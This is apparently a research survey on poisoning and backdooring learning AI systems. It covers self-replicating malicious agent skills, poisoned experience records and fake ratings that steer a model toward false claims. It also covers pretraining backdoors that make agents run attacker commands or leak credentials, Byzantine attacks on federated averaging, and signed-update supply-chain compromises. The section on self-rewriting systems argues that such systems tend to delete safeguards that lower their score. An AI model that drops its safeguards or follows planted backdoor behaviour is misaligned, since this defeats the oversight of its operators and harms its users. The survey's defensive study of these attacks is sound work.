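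When an infected assistant rewrites an attacker's text as a skill, its owner has a harder time deciding whether to approve it. She would see a proposal for a function that validates tokens, not the attacker's original text. She could judge the proposal better if the approval queue also showed which document the skill came from, which outside addresses it contacts and what data it sends.

The queue is still useful because it stops the system from changing itself without anyone knowing, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, someone has to review each skill, and a busy assistant may propose many. In one availability scenario, each skill that Hermes wrote could trigger another review and so another skill, with no upper limit. An owner who received requests at that rate would soon start approving them out of habit.

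### When an agent copies a planted skill

Many agents read skills from public libraries, so an attacker needs only permission to publish there to reach them. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 marketplace skills that found 157 malicious ones. Such skills usually do harm when an agent runs them, but their EVOMAL attack works even if the agent only reads the skill.

The planted skill surrounds its harmful code with what looks like required boilerplate. An agent that uses the skill as a template copies both into a new skill with a different name, so blocking the original by name does not block the copy.

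The researchers planted eight such skills among 232 ordinary ones and gave 153 software-repair tasks to agents running on six models. Depending on the model, the agent wrote and stored an infected skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points higher than when the harmful parts of the planted skills were removed. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the researchers' test server. The setup encouraged copying, though, because the agents had to write a reusable tool for each task and could not just run an existing one.

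Deleting the planted skills did not always end the infection. In a test in which half of the library turned over each round, the infection rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next rose to 68% after the originals were gone. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had copied the most in the main test, the infection almost disappeared. Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a formula like those used for epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

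Here c is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it has retrieved, q is the number of times per round that it retrieves the skill, and φ is the share of new skills that survive into the next round's library. If ρ is above 1, each infected skill produces more than one successor on average and the infection spreads. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose helpers that kept matching new tasks, but DeepSeek's infected skills were not retrieved for any task in the later rounds, so q fell to zero.

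The formula explains the outcome better than it predicts it. For DeepSeek, the estimate was 5.51, which would mean rapid spread, but the observed rate fell by more than half each round. The researchers had estimated q by adding each infected skill to the library alone, which left out competition from the other skills the agent had written.

### A warning in the prompt, and a quarantine

An ordinary code scanner was a weak defence against EVOMAL. It caught 85% of the infected copies, but only 7% after the researchers changed the line that contacted the network.

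Wu and colleagues' own "counter-prompt" worked much better. It is a short addition to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust boilerplate that claims to be mandatory and to copy only what the task needs. In the main tests it cut the infection rate to at most 1.8%, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. Rewording the planted skills to get around the warning raised the rate to no more than 1.3%.

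The exact instruction matters, because a general caution without the order to refuse boilerplate reduced DeepSeek's rate only from 41.8% to 30.1%. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the full counter-prompt and optimises a skill against it. The warning also mainly addresses boilerplate, but DeepSeek copied harmful code without any boilerplate in 11.1% of tasks.

Prompts that act later in the process are less effective. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested two such prompts, which tell an agent to verify its skills or resolve conflicts between them when it responds. The prompts reduced harmful responses but increased refusals, and the agents continued to generate and store malicious skills.

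The second defence in *EVOMAL* is a signed quarantine. New skills go into an area that the agent's search does not cover, and only skills signed by a trusted curator can be retrieved. Wu and colleagues prove that an infected skill written by the agent then has a negligible chance of reaching a later task, whatever the model or the attack. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The search returns only skills that the curator has both signed and entered in a protected log.
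- The agent cannot obtain the signing key or get the curator to approve its skills.
- Skills written by the agent stay in quarantine for the whole period.
- The proof makes no claim about how the first malicious skill got into the library.
- Quarantined text cannot reach the model another way, such as through an error message or a summary.

The quarantine therefore stops the spread but not the first infection. It also stops the agent from reusing anything it has written, which removes most of the reason for writing skills. A curator could review skills and release the good ones, but the guarantee would then depend on the curator's judgement. OpenClaw's queue has the same problem, though a specialist who reviews skills for many users may do better than each user alone.

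### Checking whether a skill rests on independent sources

An attacker can also poison the experience a system uses to write its skills. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* describes one such attack, PoisonedEvolution, in which an ordinary user contributes records of completed tasks. Each record makes a harmful step look like the reason the task succeeded. For example, a record might show the agent getting stuck, switching off a security check and then finishing the job.

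The attack works only if the record passes the system's filters, the system attributes the success to the harmful step, and the step remains after summarising and merging. With three hostile records in a batch of 30, SkillClaw wrote the harmful behaviour into a skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%), and Trace2Skill did so in 369 of 600 (61.5%).

Attacks succeeded much more often when the hostile record was repeated. In a smaller test on SkillClaw, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials when one of 30 records was hostile, in 21 when two were, and in all 25 when three were. Systems that learn from experience are meant to discard one-off events and keep recurring patterns, so repeating a lie a few times makes it more likely to be kept.

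These trials measured what the skills contained, not what agents did with them, and SkillClaw's optional quality checks were off. *SkillPoison* (2026) ran an adapted version of the attack on a third system, AutoSkill, and measured its effect in use. The success rate varied widely by task, from 42% on a test of logical inference to 13% on recognising paraphrases and 7% on programming tasks.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues propose checking the evidence behind a skill before the system adopts it. Their check requires support from at least three users and three distinct clusters of records, rejects a pattern if one source supplies most of the evidence, and penalises records with very similar wording. It blocked all 25 poisoned skills in a small test. Because the check uses the original records, tidy rewriting of the finished skill does not hide the attack. Checking who wrote the skill would not reveal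 the attack, since the victim's own system wrote it.

The result is encouraging but preliminary. All the hostile records in each trial came from a single cluster, which is the easiest case. The researchers also assumed that the system already had information on which records supported which skill. They tried only one legitimate pattern, which the check accepted, so the false alarm rate is unknown. By design, the check would also reject a useful trick that only one user has discovered.

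An attacker with several accounts could, over time, fake independent support for a poisoned skill. The system might also generate such support itself, because once the skill reaches other users, their agents follow it and produce new records that seem to confirm it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility but stopped their experiments after one round of learning. A defender could reduce the risk by recording which skills an agent used in each session and not counting that session as new evidence for those skills.

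### Why a safeguard that the system can rewrite may disappear

The most ambitious systems also rewrite their own workflow, including the code that decides which changes to keep. Lin and colleagues argue that safeguards inside such a system will tend to disappear, even without an attacker. The argument has three premises:

1. The system keeps the changes that raise its score.
2. The safeguard lowers the score, for example by taking time or blocking actions that would have earned points.
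3. The safeguard is part of what the system can change.

If all three hold, a version without the safeguard beats an otherwise identical version that has it. The system will then lose the safeguard if it ever tries removing it and follows its usual rule for accepting updates, even if it has no goal of escaping control. If the system had a 1% chance of trying the removal at each update and always accepted it, the safeguard would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

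The first premise depends on what the score includes. If it includes safety tests, removing the safeguard can lower the score when the tests cover the danger it guards against. The second premise is often true, but some safeguards may improve the assistant's results, such as a check that catches a wrong account number before a payment. If a safeguard has no effect on the score, selection doesn't favor removing it, but nothing prevents it from being deleted by chance.

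Whether the third premise holds depends on how the system is designed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents edit their own code, the agents can edit a safety check like any other line. An email assistant that can only add notes to its memory cannot delete a check in its payment software.

This argument describes a tendency, and the evidence for it is indirect. The automatic tuning described at the start of this report, which made one workflow refuse far fewer harmful requests, fits the pattern. But refusals fell because of how the workflow combined answers, not because the tuning deleted a safeguard. Chen and colleagues also caution that usefulness and safety need not conflict.

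An attacker can take a shortcut by changing the scoring rule. Suppose someone alters the email assistant's score so that it rewards only how quickly invoices get paid. Every step that confirms bank details then lowers the score, so the system will favor skills that skip these steps. Deleting one bad skill would not help, because the same rule would keep selecting others like it. Editing the rule normally requires write access, but an attacker who can submit ratings or influence the test cases may be able to shift the score without it.

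A safeguard that learns can also become too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes new security rules after each attack it detects. The attacker sends a real attack, which the defence correctly identifies but responds to with an overly broad rule. The defence then refuses legitimate actions, so its users may switch it off.

### Keeping safeguards out of the system's reach

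The natural response is to put the safeguard where the system cannot write. Lin and colleagues recommend this and compare it to hardware that stops a program from altering protected memory. The third premise then no longer holds, so a version without the safeguard can no longer be selected for its score.

Doing this properly takes more than moving a file. For the email assistant, it would require at least the following:

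- The assistant has no permission to edit the safeguard's code, its settings or the accounts that control them. If both run under the same user account and the assistant has a terminal, the separation exists only on paper.
- The scoring rule and the test cases are equally out of reach.
- Every payment has to pass through the safeguard. Hermes shows what happens otherwise, since it had a scanner but also a second route that avoided it.
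- The safeguard relies only on records that the assistant cannot write, like PoEM's log.
- People can update the safeguard through a separate process, because a rule that nobody can change will eventually be wrong.

The system is still under pressure to score well, so it may find a path that the safeguard doesn't cover, such as asking a colleague of the owner to make the payment. But this is easier to manage than a safeguard that can disappear, because the designers know which rule is in force and can test whether it holds.

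### A map with 25 cells

Lin and colleagues summarise the dangers in a grid. Its rows are five parts of a self-changing system (the model, memory, tools, the system's own design, and groups of agents), and its columns are five stages (initial setup, proposing a change, evaluating it, committing it, and running the result). They rate 17 of the 25 cells as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists. They rate seven more as insufficiently defended and one as partially protected.

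The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not measurements. The cells also differ in how likely and how harmful an attack would be, so 17 of 25 cells doesn't mean that 68% of the risk is undefended. The cell counts are also inexact, since the paper gives the number of cells Hermes activates as four in one place and seven in another.

The grid is more useful as a checklist of places to look for weaknesses. Lin and colleagues give the whole row for the system's own design their worst rating. That rating fits only systems that have write access to their own safeguards.

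## Learning from many users or devices when some are hostile

When a system learns from thousands of people, some of them may be hostile, and putting a safeguard out of the system's reach does not change that. A designer can either identify the hostile contributors and discard what they send, or accept that some will go unnoticed and combine the contributions so that no small group can decide the result.

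Identifying attackers works only if their contributions look different from everyone else's. Limiting every contributor's influence doesn't depend on that difference, but it also holds back honest people whose contributions are unusual. A designer can use both methods, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) cites evidence that filtering first and then limiting the influence of what remains is particularly effective.

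### Sending changes instead of data

Researchers developed many of these rules for federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stays on its owners' devices. Each round works like this:

1. A server sends the current model to the devices.
2. Each device trains the model a little on its own data.
3. The device sends back the resulting change to the weights, called an update.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the model.

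This protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting the data. A hostile participant can train on poisoned data, or skip training and send any numbers it chooses.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that a single Byzantine participant, meaning one that may behave in any way at all, can dictate the result of any plain or weighted average. If the server averages n updates and the attacker wants the result to be U, it sends n × U minus the sum of all the other updates. The attacker has to know the other updates to hit U exactly, but it can do plenty of damage without them by sending a very large update.

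### Ten numbers, two of them hostile

Suppose ten devices each send one number to a server. The eight honest ones send 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, which average 2.0. The server could combine the ten numbers with a mean, a median (here halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers in order) or a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest.

| Rule | Honest devices only | Both attackers send 100 | Both attackers send 2.3 |
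|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 21.60 | 2.06 |
| Median | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The median and the trimmed mean barely move, and sending 100 moves them no further than sending 2.3. But nobody would notice a value of 2.3, and the attackers can repeat this small push in every round.

A small push can also reverse the direction of learning. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. The model therefore takes a step in the wrong direction, even though the median worked as intended and returned a value from an honest device.

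### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

A real update contains millions or billions of numbers, and taking the median of each number across devices can produce a combination that no device proposed. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, instead selects one complete update. If there are n devices and at most f are hostile, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, then applies the update with the lowest score.

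The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so at most three of ten devices can be hostile. It also requires the honest updates to be fairly close to one another relative to their size.

Krum must count only the closest neighbours, because two attackers working together can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the update closest to all the others. In the example above, one attacker sends 100, which drags the average of all ten numbers far from the honest ones. The other sends 12.9, which is where that average ends up. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the numbers, so the simpler rule selects 12.9. Krum, with f = 2, compares each number with only its six closest neighbours and selects 2.0.

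Krum wastes information by discarding every update but one. Engineers usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) published one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by the worst-case ratio of its squared error to the variance among the honest updates. With two attackers among ten devices, their upper limit on this ratio is about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages eight updates.

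They also show that no rule can bring the ratio below f/(n − 2f). With two attackers among ten devices, that bound is one third. With 40 among 100 it is 2, and if half the devices are hostile, no guarantee is possible. Because the ratio is relative to the variance among honest devices, attackers can cause a larger error when those devices differ more from one another. People's phones hold very different data, which is much of the reason for learning from them.

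### Attacks that stay within normal variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hostile participants could get past all the defences of the time by making small, carefully chosen changes instead of large ones, without seeing anyone else's data. With 20% of the participants hostile, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. It could also plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy.

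Krum has its own weakness, which *Fall of Empires* exploits. All the attackers send the same update, which is the honest average reversed and scaled. Identical updates have zero distance between them, which lowers their scores. In a group of 23, Krum allows at most ten attackers. With ten, each score counts 11 neighbours, and nine of a hostile update's neighbours can be exact copies of it. The proof that Krum can then choose the hostile update assumes that the attackers know the honest updates and that there are enough devices.

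A more recent attack, presented in *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025), uses signs of how the server is treating the attacker's updates to adjust the balance between doing harm and looking normal. This raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47.07% against nine robust rules. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that does not require attackers to collude.

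Robust rules are useful despite these results because they limit an attacker to changes within the spread of honest updates, whereas a plain average gives a single attacker complete control. But small pushes in a consistent direction can still add up to a backdoor, so the resulting model also needs to be tested.

### One person with many accounts

Every rule so far counts participants, and each guarantee, including the v/(1 − v) limit for the averaging detector, depends on the attackers' share. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake participants to raise that share. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that this can be as simple as registering several clients that send identical or slightly different updates. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses fake participants to amplify one malicious client's poisoning.

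*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares several defences against fake clients. One defence used the median update size as its reference. With 15 fake clients, the median came from a fake client, and the resulting medical model's score fell to 0.435, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to similar updates, on the assumption that fake clients resemble one another more than honest ones do. Against fakes that sent near-identical updates, it kept the score at 0.888 even when 60% of the clients were fake. When the attacker adapted, FoolsGold reduced the weight of the honest clients instead. The same adaptive attack did not affect the robust averaging rules as long as the fakes were a minority.

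A detector can do well against a fake majority that no averaging rule could withstand, but a skilled attacker can turn it against honest users. The study's proposed defense is to verify each participant's identity before it may contribute. This is practical for a group of hospitals, but less so for a free app that anyone can join. It also does not stop a verified participant who turns hostile, a case the researchers tested separately by having real clients train on reversed labels.

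### Letting separate models vote

Robust averaging gives guarantees about each training step, which can be hard to translate into guarantees about what the finished model will do. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain a guarantee for individual answers by training many models on separate data and letting them vote. (The same separation makes it cheaper to delete data later.)

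A fixed formula assigns each training item to one of k portions, using only the content of the item itself. The system trains one model on each portion and answers with whatever most models choose. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. An inserted or deleted item changes only one portion.
2. That portion affects only one model, so the item can change at most one vote.
3. A changed vote takes one from the winner and may give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the lead by at most two.

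Suppose 50 models classify a photo, and 34 vote for "cat", 13 for "dog" and three for other animals. If ten votes change, the count is at worst 24 to 23 and "cat" still wins, but an eleventh change could alter the answer. The system can therefore certify this answer against any ten inserted or deleted items, whatever they contain. Altering an existing item counts as deleting one and inserting another, so the certificate covers only five alterations.

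According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool the system when trained without poisoned data.

Accuracy is lower because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many images an attacker can insert or delete while the system still guarantees correct answers on at least half of the test images.

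| Task | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, each of 50 models trains on 1,000 of the 50,000 images, and the system can tolerate only nine poisoned ones. Adding models lowers that tolerance, because weaker models disagree more and the winning label's lead in the vote shrinks.

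Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn what images look like from the full collection, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by systematically using each item in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture holds and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to text by taking a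 vote on each next token.

Levine and Feizi's certificate holds only up to a certain number of malicious items, and a single user who uploads 1,000 images can easily exceed that number. A designer could instead assign data to models by account, so that each account could change at most one vote. An attacker could still change more votes by creating fake accounts.

### Counting months instead of items

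*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes that an attacker can choose when to post items but cannot falsify the date that the system records. It therefore measures an attack by its earliness, meaning how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned item to the last. Neither measure depends on the number of poisoned items, which an attacker may be able to increase at will.

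Their defence trains a new model each month on recent data, and the latest k models vote. Suppose k = 24, each model uses one month of data, and all 24 agree on an answer. An attack that began eight months ago could have influenced at most eight models, so the other 16 would still outvote them, no matter how many items the attacker posted. If each model used three months of data, a one-month attack could influence three models, so longer training windows weaken the guarantee.

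The test used 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, and the model had to predict which of 41 sections each belonged to. A model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Voting with 24 monthly models lowered accuracy only slightly. For a sizable share of the headlines, it also guaranteed that the answer would not change under attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The voting method needs almost no extra training if the operator already trains a new model every month.

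The drawback is again that a genuine change looks like an attack. If the correct answer changes and every older model keeps voting for the old one, the new answer takes 13 months to win a majority. This can matter a lot. On the world news headlines, a model trained on the latest month scored 59.00%, while one trained on the latest 12 months scored 25.56%.

The periods also have to be long enough that an attacker would find them hard to wait through. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 24 successive versions would cover only five days, and an attacker can easily keep going for that long.

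Wang and Feizi's guarantee covers only the votes of separately trained models, but many deployed systems keep adjusting one model. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study this harder case, where an attacker watches the model learn and chooses each new poisoned item accordingly. They calculate limits on the damage and use them to design more robust learning methods, particularly for learning from human feedback.

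### When users' ratings become training data

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and some companies train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use these ratings to train a model toward a false statement, even though users can rate only what the model has written and can't supply text of their own. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. The random choice makes both statements likely enough for a vote to have an effect.

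In a simulation with an open model of 7 billion parameters, 200 of 2,000 ratings promoted false claims about imaginary things, such as an animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

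Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a piece of fake financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before any poisoning. The researchers suggest that this is because most ordinary ratings concern other subjects, so they neither support nor oppose the false claim. The same problem arose in the invented task with 10,000 features, where most honest examples carried no information about the feature under attack. A robust average cannot help if no honest contributor has rated anything about the subject of the false claim.

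The effect was much weaker when users asked open questions. The false claims about imaginary things and financial news didn't appear in normal answers until the attack reached a very large scale. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the worrying exception. After only 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions used a web request that skipped a standard security check. The researchers suspect it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

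Hillel and colleagues tried a second training method, DPO, and describe the results as comparable. But the figures they report for it are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They did not attack a live service, which may have filters they could not test.

Limiting how many ratings count per account would make the attack harder, but with a limit of ten, an attacker would need only ten accounts to supply 100 ratings. A company could also block this particular trick by ignoring ratings of answers whose wording came from the user's own prompt, since the attacker has to put the false statement in the prompt to get the model to repeat it.

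### Models that adapt to each batch

Some image classifiers adjust themselves to the inputs they are processing, a technique called test-time adaptation. For example, if a batch of photos is unusually dark, the model can recalculate its internal averages to suit dark photos before it labels them. It does this without any correct labels to learn from.

One person's photo can affect the label on another's when a model adapts to both in the same batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) shows that malicious inputs can make the model misclassify other, unaltered inputs in the batch. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a low proportion of poisoned inputs could significantly reduce a model's accuracy.

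Some of the strongest attacks assume a lot of knowledge. The tests in *MedBN* (2024) mainly consider an attacker who knows the model, the defence and everything in the batch. The paper proposes replacing the averages that the model calculates from each batch with medians, for the same reason that the median helped with the ten numbers. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) sets up a more realistic test, in which attackers and ordinary users query the same model, and measures the errors on the ordinary users' inputs. A service could also avoid mixing different users' inputs in a batch and reset the model between users, but the model would then have less data to adapt to.

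### About 250 documents

Companies often assume that a small amount of poisoned data will do no harm if the dataset is large enough. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, which uses huge amounts of text from the web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as they would in practice, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size.

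The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the training data, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

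The backdoor was fairly harmless: it made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they also taught a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In all of these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

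A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, it survived all the later training stages:

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: a file path containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
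|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts on which the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The file path is the more dangerous trigger because it can occur naturally on the company's own computers, without the attacker placing it there. Poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose usually worked better than imitation conversations, so a filter for chat-formatted text would miss the more effective attack.

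However, 0.1% of this training text is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as in the 250-document attack. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time. The figure of 250 should therefore not be treated as a general threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to leak its user's credentials, and in 161 training runs the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. They agree with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. But in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attacks with the same number of poisoned examples succeeded between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on which examples the attacker used.

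The v/(1 − v) limit does not help against backdoors, because it relies on honest data to correct the learner, and almost no honest document contains a backdoor's trigger. A user of a product like Composer therefore cannot be assumed harmless just because they contribute a small share of the data. However, neither study tested reinforcement learning on users' reactions, so the number of malicious interactions an attacker would need in that setting is unknown.

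Voting could in principle guarantee protection against 250 inserted documents, but it would take at least 500 models, even if they always agreed. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 0.5 billion. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, each model would have 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, making it useless as an assistant.

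A less demanding option would be to require several independent contributors to support each thing the system learns, like the check that Chen, Jiang and colleagues proposed for skills. This suits memories and skills, which people can read, but it is much harder to apply to weights.

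## What a signed update proves and what it does not

Even if a company combines its users' contributions carefully, an attacker could replace the new model on its way to the machines that run it, without needing to poison those contributions. Software makers prevent this by signing their updates.

A valid signature shows that an update is authentic, meaning it came from the named party and nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the update is trustworthy, meaning it works as its users need and does nothing harmful. People easily confuse the two because an authentic update to ordinary software from a competent company is usually trustworthy too. The difference matters more for a system that learns from strangers, because an honest company can correctly sign a model that those strangers have poisoned.

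Signatures rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The vendor signs an update by combining the update's hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce new ones. The HMAC codes in PoEM's log differ because checking an entry requires the same secret key as writing one.

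### Dividing the keys

A vendor with one signing key has two problems. A thief who steals the key can sign anything, and the signature does not tell a device whether a genuine update is the latest one. The Update Framework, or TUF, an open design for update systems that dates from 2009, addresses both by dividing the work among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a different file:

- Root signs the list of keys that each role may use. Devices come with a trusted copy of this list.
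- Targets signs the hashes and sizes of the actual update files.
- Snapshot signs a list of the current versions of all the targets files.
- Timestamp signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot. An automatic process signs it again at regular intervals, and each statement soon expires.

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server because it is used constantly. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, keeping the snapshot role separate allows its keys to stay offline, where they are harder to steal. The root and targets keys should stay offline too.

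TUF's *Security* lists the attacks that the design is meant to stop. The main ones are:

| Attack | How it works | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The attacker offers an old, correctly signed version that has a known flaw | The device refuses version numbers lower than those it has already seen |
| Freeze | The attacker keeps presenting the version the device already has | The timestamp statement expires, which alerts the device |
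| Mix-and-match | The attacker combines genuine files from different dates | The snapshot lists the versions that belong together |
| Endless data | The attacker sends a file that never ends and fills the disk | The device stops downloading at the signed size |
| One stolen key | The thief signs a malicious file | Important roles can require several signatures, and each key works for only one role |

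TUF can't force an attacker who controls the network to deliver an update, but the device will notice that something is wrong. An attacker who steals only the timestamp key could hide new updates for a while by vouching for an old snapshot, but could not get a malicious file accepted.

The root role replaces a stolen key by signing a new list of trusted keys. When the root keys themselves change, a device accepts the new list only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. This fails if a thief has stolen enough root keys to meet the threshold. In that case, the TUF specification advises vendors to assume attackers have taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

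Frequent updates fit this design poorly. TUF does not allow online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. A vendor that released a model to its customers' devices every five hours would need people to sign with offline keys about five times a day, including at night. Automating the signing would remove much of the protection that offline keys provide.

Because of the rule against old versions, a vendor that wants to return its customers to an earlier model after an attack has to publish new signed metadata that points to the old file and has a higher version number.

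### Two repositories for vehicles

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and the manufacturer may need to choose different software for each car. Doing this automatically requires keeping a signing key online. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems therefore made manufacturers choose between customising updates on demand and limiting the damage from a compromised server.

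Uptane, a standard based on TUF's roles, avoids this choice by using two repositories. People control the Image repository, which holds all the approved software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository runs automatically and decides what each car should install. An update works as follows:

1. Each control unit signs a report with the hash of the software it has installed, and the car sends these reports to the Director.
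2. The Director compares them with its inventory and signs a list of software for this particular car.
3. The car's main unit checks that the Director's list agrees with the signed information in the Image repository.
4. The control units verify their new software, install it and report again.

An attacker who takes over the Director can't make the main unit accept software that is missing from the Image repository, but might still choose an unsuitable combination of genuine files. Smaller units may check only the Director's list, so they depend on the main unit to check that list against the Image repository.

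The Uptane standard explicitly excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the system that builds the software. Both threats matter for learning systems, and a compromise at the software company SolarWinds showed how serious they can be.

### Harmful code with a correct signature

In 2020, customers of SolarWinds installed malicious updates to Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the attackers added a malicious version of one file to SolarWinds' software process. The file was then signed with the company's legitimate certificate.

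The change happened while SolarWinds was building the software. The security firm CrowdStrike found malware that monitored the build and replaced a source file with a malicious one, according to mnemonic's *SolarWinds Supply Chain Compromise* (2020). FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that several of the altered updates were signed between March and May 2020 and posted on SolarWinds' own update site.

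A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. TUF would not have helped either, because the update was new, came from the right company and matched its signed hash. The TUF specification treats update files as "opaque to the framework", so TUF does not check what they do. Testing on the day of installation could also have missed the malware, which stayed dormant for up to two weeks and stopped if it found certain analysis tools.

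According to CISA's account, SolarWinds itself signed the wrong file, which better protection for its signing key would not have prevented. Some accounts, including *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, instead treat the case as a leaked signing key, which would be an easier problem to solve.

### Records of how software was built

One response is to record how a file was made as well as who signed it. This provenance record might name the source code, the build system and the settings. SLSA is a widely used standard for such records. In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a software project, and published 84 malicious package files with valid SLSA provenance.

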